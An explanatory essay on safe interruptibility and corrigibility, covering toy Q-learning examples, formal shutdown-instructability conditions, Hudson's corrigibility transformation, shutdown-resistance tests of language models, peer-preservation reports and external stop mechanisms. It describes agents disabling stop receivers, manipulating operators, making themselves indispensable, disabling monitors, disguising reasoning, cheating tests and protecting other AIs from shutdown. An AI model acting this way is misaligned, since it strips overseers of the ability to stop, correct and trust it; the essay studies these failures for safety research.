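Say the warehouse robot can reach the boxes by two aisles. The dry aisle takes slightly more battery power, so each box earns 0.99 instead of 1. The other aisle has a puddle, and the splash knocks out the robot's receiver for the stop signal until a technician repairs it. With a discount factor of 0.9, always using the wet aisle is worth 10 and always using the dry one is worth 9.9, so Q-learning settles on the wet aisle. Whether the receiver works has no effect on the Q-values, so the robot disables it as a side effect of saving battery power, not to keep its supervisor from stopping it.

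The definition of safe interruptibility even requires this choice, because the best policy for a world without interruptions goes through the puddle. A robot that avoided the puddle to protect its receiver would fall short of that policy by 0.1 at every step, so it would fail both the strong and the weak test.

By contrast, the definition of corrigibility that Soares and colleagues gave in 2015 includes a tendency to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least to tell the programmers about the damage. The Arbital entry on Armstrong's utility indifference likewise lists wanting to preserve the button as a separate requirement, in addition to neither preventing nor causing a press.

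### Stopping halfway

Soares and colleagues also describe an agent that has started constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it immediately lets go of all its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

Suppose a Q-learning agent operates a crane. Swinging a beam high over the site earns 1 point, and a slower route that keeps the beam near the ground earns 0.9. A supervisor stops one lift in twenty. Stopping on the high route leaves the beam hanging over the workers, which loses 50 points. The high route is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 on average, and the low route about 0.86. The agent still picks the high route. It correctly learns that standing still with a raised beam is a terrible action, but it values the raised position by the best action available there,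 which is to continue the lift.

A better interruption policy, such as lowering the beam before stopping, would help. But it has to start from whatever position the agent has put itself in, and there may be no clear ground below the beam.

Orseau and Armstrong noticed a version of this problem but did not solve it. In their conclusion, they describe interruptions that are scheduled, such as every night at 2am for an hour, or announced in advance. People would then want the agent to accept the interruption and plan its work so that the interruption does little damage. Orseau and Armstrong wrote that this might require "a completely different solution".

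Preparing for an interruption requires the same knowledge as avoiding it. At 1:55am the warehouse robot could start moving a pallet of frozen food, a job that takes ten minutes and earns 1 point. If the 2am interruption leaves the pallet in the aisle for an hour, the food thaws and the robot loses 5 points. A Q-learning robot starts the job every night, while a Sarsa robot can learn to wait until 3am. But if the stop signal does not reach the far end of the warehouse, a Sarsa robot can also learn to avoid the interruption by being there at 2am.

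### Work that other agents carry on

The override replaces only one agent's actions. If a purchasing agent has passed ten orders to other programs before its supervisor stops it, the orders still go through. The agent earned the same reward for delegating whether or not anyone could recall the orders, so it had no reason to keep them recallable. The indifferent agent of 2015 likewise had no reason to make its machines obey the button. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that an agent that has copied itself may still influence its surroundings after people shut it down.

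*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which cites the 2016 paper, proposes tracking every sub-process that an agent has started or handed to others, so that overseers can stop the whole computation. It also proposes a safe way to resume the work if the interruption turns out to be unwarranted. The surrounding system would have to do the tracking, since the agent gains nothing from it.

### What control would require

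In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) turned these worries into definitions. Their running example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, and if they do ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

Their model has five parts in a chain. The agent makes a first decision, the human requests shutdown or does not, the agent makes a second decision, the agent shuts down or keeps running, and the human ends up with some utility U, where 0 is neutral. The agent counts as shut down only if any agents it has created have also stopped. The model separates the second decision from the shutdown because an agent may decide to obey when it no longer can.

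An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it has three properties:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1. This must hold even for a request that the human would not normally make.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can see, they should expect a worse result from letting the agent continue than from shutting it down. The agent must ensure that this holds with probability 1.
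- Caution: if the agent shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0.

Together these conditions guarantee that the human does not lose on average. In situations where continuing looks worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does, so the human gets the value of shutdown. In all other situations, the human gets at least that much. The human's average is therefore no lower than the average value of shutdown, which is at least 0 by the caution condition.

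The caution requirement is meant to prevent an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, a system that runs an electricity network might let every backup decay. Keeping it running is then worth −2 to the public, while switching it off causes blackouts worth −10. The system would obey a shutdown request, but a vigilant operator would not make one, so the public is left with −2.

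Vigilance depends partly on the human, so an agent can be shutdown instructable with one overseer and not with another. An operator who requests shutdown every time is vigilant whatever the agent does, but gets no work out of it. An operator who knows more about the agent's plans needs to request it less often. Even with a vigilant operator, the definition permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt mention an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human has no need to stop this agent, because letting it continue is a net benefit.

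They classify interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference for agents that make many decisions in a row. In their terms, the 2016 override makes the agent's own body obedient, as long as the receiver works and θ is close to 1. It does nothing to keep the supervisor vigilant or make stopping harmless.

### When indifference is enough

Carey and Everitt's Proposition 16 gives four conditions under which utility indifference produces a controllable agent. The agent has a normal goal and a large penalty for failing to shut down on request, and it receives the usual compensation.

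1. Any first decision that is best for the normal goal, assuming no shutdown request comes, leaves the human vigilant.
2. After any such decision, the agent is still able to obey every request that actually comes, which includes stopping the agents it has created.
3. Whatever the agent's policy, the human has some chance of requesting shutdown and some chance of not requesting it.
4. Whatever the agent's policy, shutting it down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

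The third condition is technical, since the compensation compares two averages, one with a request and one without, and neither exists if its case has probability zero. The size of the penalty is also technical. If the normal goal's value always lies between −10 and 10, and every disobedient policy would ignore a request at least 1% of the time, the proof requires a penalty above 2 × 10 / 0.01 = 2,000.

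The first two conditions matter most, and they assume much of what an operator would want the method to deliver. An agent pursuing its normal goal must happen to leave people well informed and keep itself stoppable. In both the puddle and the ten orders examples, a small gain for that goal leads the agent to do otherwise.

Even when all four hold, the agent is only "weakly" instructable. It obeys the requests that actually occur, but the proposition does not constrain its response to a request that it gave no chance of occurring. AI safety researcher Alexander Turner had suggested testing control by asking whether an agent would still serve people if they changed their minds. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent passes this test for every change of mind that leaves the human vigilant if and only if it is fully obedient and ensures vigilance. A chatbot that would ignore a request from its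 most contented users fails the test, even if those users never make one.

Causal indifference, which uses the do() operation, requires weaker conditions. The agent adds two quantities: its expected normal utility if the designer sets the request to "no", and its expected shutdown utility if the designer sets it to "yes". An agent that writes software for heavy machinery then scores 9 + 0 if the machines halt on request and 10 − 1,000 if they don't, so it makes them halt. The first condition is almost unchanged, but the second now requires only that some obedient policy exists, and the agent becomes fully instructable.

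### An indifferent agent that manipulates its operator

Carey and Everitt's counterexample violates that first condition. An AI system chooses whether to manipulate its operator. Half of operators are better off if it continues, and the other half are better off if it shuts down. Operators who aren't manipulated request shutdown exactly when it is better for them, but manipulation stops half of those who should request it from doing so.

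| Operator | Probability | Utility without manipulation | Utility with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits if the system continues | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Should stop it, and does so even if manipulated | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Should stop it, but fails to if manipulated | 1/4 | 0 | −3 |
| Average | | 0.5 | −0.25 |

(The paper's printed formulas for the request and the utility contain slips. The values here fit its description and its published average of −1/4.)

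The system's normal reward is 1 for continuing, plus a small amount, say 0.1, for manipulation. A utility-indifferent system assumes that no shutdown request will come, so it expects 1.1 if it manipulates and 1 if it doesn't, and it chooses to manipulate. It still stops if the operator asks it to. A causally indifferent system makes the same choice.

Indifference removes an agent's motive to manipulate people in order to stay on, but the agent may have other motives. A chatbot, for example, might flatter its users because flattery keeps them talking, and it would do so even if it had no off button. A safely interruptible learner has the same weakness, because it also learns whatever earns the most reward without interruptions.

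An indifferent agent also has no motive to warn anyone if it foresees that its own actions would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad drops the usual requirement that an agent not cause shutdown requests, arguing that encouraging one may be desirable in that case.

Carey and Everitt propose a more direct algorithm, which maximises reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. It works by construction, but vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, and a designer who could specify that could simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Another approach is to build an agent that is unsure of its goal and treats a shutdown request as evidence about it. Carey and Everitt note that such an agent may ignore people it considers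 irrational, or start from mistaken assumptions about what they want.

### An agent that can see its own button

Yudkowsky treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, seen from a machine-learning standpoint. He called the 2016 paper groundbreaking but saw two gaps. The method changes only what happens after an interruption has happened, so it does not help with an agent that foresees its first interruption and realises that it must keep running to reach its goals. Also, an agent that can reflect on its own code would have no reason to want to keep the interruptibility code.

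An agent can plan far ahead and still be safely interruptible, as the universal agent of Theorem 18 is. Its plans are safe because it works out what would follow if its chosen actions were carried out, and none of the models it considers contains the override. Yudkowsky's objection applies to an agent whose model does contain the override.

Hudson, whose own method changes the agent's goal so that it accepts updates, likewise writes that the 2016 result requires state spaces that include neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. The 2016 scheme keeps θ and the initiation function out of the environment, but in a real machine both are code on a chip that is part of the environment.

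Suppose the warehouse robot's model includes a state called "switched off". The robot cannot do anything in that state, so its highest Q-value there is low, however well it would otherwise have acted. Q-learning passes that low value back to the trips that led to it. If half of the trips end this way and earn nothing, the robot is back in the rainy version of its task, and it stays inside. The formula has not changed, but Q-learning ignores an interruption only if the robot could have gone on acting from the same state, and it cannot act from "switched off".

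An agent that models its own hardware has a related problem. It chooses commands to its motors, and it can predict that a command will fail while the override is active. This makes its forecasts more accurate, and it then expects more reward in places where nobody can press the button. If it can also edit its own files, it will evaluate deleting the override as it does any other action.

Hudson's condition is somewhat stricter than the proof needs. A state can include the signal if the signal only replaces the agent's action and the program records the action carried out. Both conditions held in the 2017 off-switch grid, where Rainbow left the button alone. But the designer has to ensure that the signal does nothing besides replace actions, and this becomes harder as the agent learns more about the machine it runs on.

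### What Orseau and Armstrong claimed

Orseau and Armstrong assumed a correct reward function and addressed only bias in learning, so their 2016 paper does not try to prevent most of these failures. They had in mind an operator who takes control of a misbehaving robot, gets it out of a delicate situation, or borrows it for a task it never learned.

If the reward in the manipulation example were the operator's own utility, the system's expected reward would be 1 without manipulation and −1/3 with it, even if it assumed that no request would come, so it would leave the operator alone. A correct reward also makes a broken receiver less serious after training, because little of the robot's behavior then needs correcting. When the reward is assumed to be correct, the button is a training aid. Many people want the button to protect against a wrong reward, but the theorems do not guarantee that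 protection.

A correct reward does not make the crane safe, though, because a raised beam does harm only if the crane stops, and the agent plans as if it won't. The designer would have to penalise the agent for every moment that a beam hangs over people. A penalty of 0.02 for each trip through the puddle would likewise make the robot take the dry aisle. Such penalties work for hazards the designer has thought of, but they cannot be a general solution if the agent can also interfere with its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a class of tasks that includes an off action and a tampering action. The tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary one, so an agent that maximises total reward has an obvious reason to take it.

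*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that regulators should rely on permissions that limit what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it, and on external layers that work without the system's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* similarly advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, and makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

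An engineer could wire the warehouse robot's motors to lose power whenever the receiver fails. If a repair takes ten steps, the wet aisle is then worth only about 1.5, compared with 9.9 for the dry one, so a robot using Q-learning learns to take the dry aisle, which protects the receiver. The ordinary stop signal still works through the override, so the robot does not learn to avoid it. But the robot would now gain from any way of powering its motors while the receiver is broken, so the engineer has to put that wiring out of its reach.

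## Checking whether the theorem covers a language-model agent

Most agents that people now need to stop are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or an email account. A surrounding program, the harness, passes text to the model, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. The 2016 theorems do not cover these agents as developers usually build them, although a designer can restore some of the required conditions. The table goes through the conditions for Q-learning.

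| Condition | Typical language-model agent | Can a designer restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards lie between fixed limits | Holds, for example with test scores from 0 to 1 | No need |
| Every state and action has its own stored value | Fails | Only in very small tasks |
| Each update values the next state by its best action | Fails with policy gradients | Partly, with a critic |
| The agent tries every action in every state again and again | Fails | Partly, with training environments that reset |
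| Training continues without end | Fails | No, but freezing the weights removes part of the problem |
| A stop replaces the agent's action and does nothing else | Fails if the stop arrives as text | Yes, in the harness |
| The program records the action carried out | Depends on the harness | Yes |

### Learning without a table

For a language model, the state includes at least the text it has read so far. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 pieces. A limit on length keeps this number finite, as the theorem requires. But a long history will almost never occur twice, so the agent cannot repeatedly try every action in that state.

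The text may also leave out facts that matter, such as what a colleague just changed in a shared file. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that people increasingly deploy agents in settings where the usual assumptions fail. The next state may depend on more than the present one, some steps are irreversible, and the agent sees only part of its surroundings. A sandbox that resets after every run returns the agent to the same starting point during training, but it does not make the agent try everything. A language model explores by sampling, so it mostly tries commands it already assigns high probability. If a command has a one-in-a-billion probability on each attempt, the model has only a 0.1% chance of sampling it in a million attempts.

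Developers usually train these models with policy gradients. Suppose a coding agent can either ask a supervisor before it runs a command or run it without asking. If nobody stops it, it completes 90% of its tasks when it asks and 80% when it doesn't. Suppose also that the supervisor stops half of the runs in which it asks, and the trainer scores a stopped run as 0. Asking then scores 0.45 on average and not asking scores 0.8, so training teaches the agent not to ask. Deleting the stopped runs would restore the scores to 0.9 and 0.8, but only if the supervisor picked those runs at random. A critic that values each new situation by the agent's own next choice, as Safe Sarsa does, would in principle remove the penalty for asking. But the proof that such values converge also assumes that they are stored in a table.

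A network also shares its parameters among all situations, so an interruption during a coding task can change how the agent handles email. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that gives a pessimistic result about such generalisation. They assume that training fixes the agent's behaviour only in the situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. They consider a new situation in which one action shuts the agent down and others lead to states that it can keep returning to. If the agent discounts future rewards only slightly, swapping two rewards turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that does not. With nine states that the agent can keep returning to, the chance that it favours shutdown is at most one in ten.

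Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because language models apply what they have learned to new cases. In his example, a model that has learned to leave other people's garden snakes alone will probably leave an albino snake alone too. This objection is sound for situations that resemble the training data. Researchers have to measure how far a habit of accepting shutdown carries over, because the answer doesn't follow from either theorem.

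### Limited training and stops that arrive as text

Developers train a language model for a limited time and then usually freeze its weights, so later interruptions cannot change them. But developers may train the next version on logs of interrupted runs, and an agent that keeps notes can read about earlier interruptions and plan around them.

A guarantee for limited training would have to bound the error remaining after a given number of steps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove one for a different kind of override, in which a trusted mentor, such as a human, takes control. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a large loss, −L, possible. Once it expects high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands over control whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random moments to learn from the mentor. The number of steps on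 which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than about T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps.

Even this guarantee needs a very long run. With a discount factor of 0.9, the random handovers alone still put the mentor in control about 19% of the time around step one million. The theorem puts an upper limit on the sum of the squared shortfalls, but if L is 10, one term of that limit exceeds the largest possible sum until about step 380 million, so the limit excludes no possible outcome before then. The agent is also a variant of AIXI, so no computer can run it exactly.

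A stop instruction sent as text does not fit the 2016 scheme, because it does not override the agent's action. The agent reads the message and then chooses what to do, so the objection that the stop signal is part of the agent's state fully applies.

When an operator presses stop, the harness can restore this condition by replacing the model's next command with a fixed one, such as saving the work and waiting, and recording the fixed command instead of the model's. If the harness ends the run instead, the trainer has to value the final state by the reward the agent could still have received, because valuing it at 0 would teach the agent to avoid being stopped.

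### What the shutdown tests found

In the best-known shutdown tests, the model is told of the stop in text. In the maths test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, a model counted as resisting if it managed to answer more problems after the announcement.

Thorstad reports that Grok 4, which resisted shutdown most often of the thirteen models, still did so 67% of the time, down from 72%, when the user added that the instruction to comply applied even if shutdown interfered with its task. When the instruction had priority over "literally any other instruction", the rate fell to 2%. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, mention that most models in the same study resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in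 the user's message. This is surprising because models normally give the system prompt precedence.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version.

| What the user or the program told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Asking for the next problem will shut you down | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier instruction to comply | 84% |
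| The same, with a statement that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after you have finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs each. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to hand in answers early, so the 7% figure does not mean that Gemini evaded shutdown in the other 93% of runs. A 100% rate does not rule out resistance either, since a model that resisted on average once in 400 runs would still have about an 8% chance of complying 1,000 times in a row.

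Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. The user had told the model to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that prevented it from doing so. In a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, Gemini also wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle.

A reader of the post objected that a model follows the usual argument for why agents resist shutdown if it works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and acts on this. In the reader's view, explicit instructions outweigh that argument for now, but nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. A member of the team answered that the results fit a narrow motive to finish the assigned task and are not evidence of a general drive. A member of Schlatter's team has since agreed that a drive to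 complete tasks explains much of the resistance, but added that the strongest instruction did not eliminate the resistance in every model. The two teams therefore largely agree about the cause, and even a narrow motive is enough to make an off switch unreliable. They differ more over how much can be inferred about future agents from this behaviour.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction strict priority, so that the agent compares its options by obedience first and by task performance only to break ties. No amount of work can then outweigh a stop. If obeying a stop were instead worth 100 points and each solved problem 1 point, an agent that could solve 101 more problems by ignoring the stop would do better to ignore it. But an agent that applied strict priority to average outcomes would give up all its useful work to make disobedience even slightly less likely. Demanding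 strict priority in a prompt does not guarantee it either, since Grok 4 still disobeyed 2% of the time.

Newer studies go beyond the maths test. The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, describes work at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. Models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception and manipulation to stop other AI systems from being shut down, although nobody had told them to.

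Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried to change a small model's choices about shutdown by adjusting its internal activity. The program made this adjustment when a detector found a description of a shutdown and the model preferred to keep the process running. The final test presented 96 shutdown scenarios in two answer orders each, and the method changed the preferred answer to "stop" in 2 of the 192 cases. It changed no decisions in unrelated tasks. The model only chose between two letters, and its choices did not affect a real process.

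### Why these results do not test the theorem

The 2016 theorem concerns what an agent learns from repeated overrides if it meets the theorem's conditions. The maths tests used models whose weights did not change, and they announced the stop in text. These tests therefore neither refute the theorem when models often resist nor confirm it when they fully comply, especially since a change of wording was enough to produce full compliance.

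A safely interruptible agent would do well on the maths test. It would plan as if no shutdown were coming and ask for the next problem, and the script would then shut it down. The models that resisted shutdown had taken the announcement into account.

A relevant experiment would train two copies of a language-model agent on the same tasks, with the harness overriding some actions of one copy. Researchers would then let both work without interruptions and check whether the overridden copy had learned to avoid the situations in which the overrides occurred. None of these shutdown studies did this.

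The results on protecting other systems fall outside the theorem for a different reason: another system's shutdown is an event in the agent's environment, not an override of the agent's own actions. If the other system helps the agent earn reward, even a safely interruptible agent has a reason to keep that system running.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson assumes the agent can see the stop signal, and changes the agent's goal instead of hiding the signal. The corrigibility transformation turns an existing goal into a new one in four steps.

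1. Let the agent refuse. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts a shutdown or another change of goal and one that refuses it. Refusal costs nothing, so an agent with the old goal no longer gains from costlier ways to avoid a stop.
2. Make the agent short-sighted. The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so the agent considers only the reward for its present action and has no reason to protect its goal for later. The reward equals the action's long-term value under the old goal, which keeps the agent competent.
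3. Calculate this value as if the agent refused. Both versions of an action receive the same value, so refusal brings no advantage.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for the version that accepts.

The numbers from the 2017 off-switch grid show the effect with δ = 1.

| Choice | Value under the old goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 42 | 42 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | −29 | 43 |
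| Detour to the button, refuse shutdown | 38 | 38 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 38 | 39 |

The agent receives its reward after it has chosen an action but before it carries it out, so the action cannot raise that reward by affecting the reward system. Hudson proves that the new goal performs as well as the old one until someone requests a change. The proof assumes that the old goal assigns no value to its own survival and that the same actions have the same effects under either goal.

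An agent may also create other agents. Hudson's extended version adds a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating one that resists changes. The designer has to list the actions that create such an agent, and Hudson leaves a full definition open. The list may be hard to complete for a language model that can start new agents with a single command.

In Hudson's first gridworld experiment, the agent had to cross two cells that each shut it down with 90% probability. One belonged to an authorised channel and the other to an unauthorised one, which was the only one the agent was supposed to disable. The table gives the share of 64 training runs in which the trained agent accepted the authorised shutdown, and the share in which it disabled the authorised channel.

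| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the authorised channel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

The 89% is close to the maximum because the signal came only 90% of the time. Most of the agents that could not refuse disabled the channel instead, which shows why Hudson begins by allowing refusal.

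In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a change of goal. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the change in 95% to 98% of runs, compared with about 5% after standard training. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful (96%), but less well where it was scarce (74%). Agents that could not refuse the change learned to avoid the supervised fruit, much as a Sarsa agent avoids its supervisor.

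Hudson gave language models the new goal in a prompt instead of training them on it. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo each received 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt instructed them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected that they intended to.

| Goal in the prompt | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Disguised their reasoning |
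|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests, with no way to disable the monitor | 92% | 0% | 16% |
| Pass the tests, with a way to disable it | 87% | 73% | 17% |
| Transformed goal, with a way to disable it | 92% | 1% | 0.1% |

The drop from 73% to 1% is large, but the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The experiment shows that these models follow such an instruction. Hudson leaves the effect of training on the transformed reward to further experiments.

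When Hudson presented the idea online, a reader objected that the agent first has to learn what happens if it refuses changes, which seems safe only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model with a good picture of the world would need less practice, and that any training outside a simulation carries similar risks. The paper adds that accepting and refusing have the same consequences as long as nobody requests a change, so the agent can learn about both by doing either. It still has to predict what happens after it refuses a request to stop, though. Hudson suggests letting the accepting version fail to accept with some probability during training, which brings back a button that works only part of the time.

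The same reader asked how the method could work with policy gradients, since a language model samples its actions rather than looking up the best one. Hudson answered that it could use a critic. The program samples several actions, averages their predicted rewards, weighted by probability, and makes the actions above the average more likely. Suppose an agent in the off-switch grid chooses the four options in the table with probabilities of 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%. The average reward is 40.7, so training at first favours both versions of the direct route. Once the average passes 42, only the version that accepts shutdown keeps becoming more likely.

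This answer makes the method compatible with policy gradients, but it relies on the critic's predictions. Both versions of an action use the same prediction, so an error in it cannot make refusal look better than acceptance. An error can still make the agent take the detour again if the critic overrates that route by more than 4 points relative to the direct one.

### Stopping the agent from outside

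A shutdown mechanism in the surrounding system can work even if the agent's training has gone wrong. The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for putting this mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop. It also recommends steps short of a full shutdown, so an operator could slow, pause or isolate an agent before ending its work. Some of the proposals it describes group an agent's actions so that an operator can undo them together.

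OpenAI has introduced external stops for models still in development, and these don't require the model to agree. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a separate mechanism stops the model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

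The 35 seconds exclude the time people need to notice a problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule under which OpenAI halts a flagged process unless its staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that issued a command every ten seconds could carry out 180 commands in that time.

Finding the right process to stop can take even longer. *The Law of Stop* describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a test began communicating and reached the internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and ended the attack before knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took another four days to determine that the agents were its own.

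The same analysis covers 1,213 incidents of AI harm and finds no stop in about 80%. Where a stop would have been possible, most cases with agents lacked the technical means, while most cases of informational, economic or societal harm lacked someone with the authority to act. Only seven of forty laws and other governance documents in the survey contain binding requirements for stopping a system.

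The trainer also has to decide what the agent learns from an external stop. If the stop ends a whole training job before the next update, the agent learns nothing from it. If it ends a single run and the trainer scores that run as a failure, the agent learns to avoid whatever led to the stop, which may include telling its supervisors about a problem. Leaving such runs out of training brings back the bias from deleting interrupted episodes.
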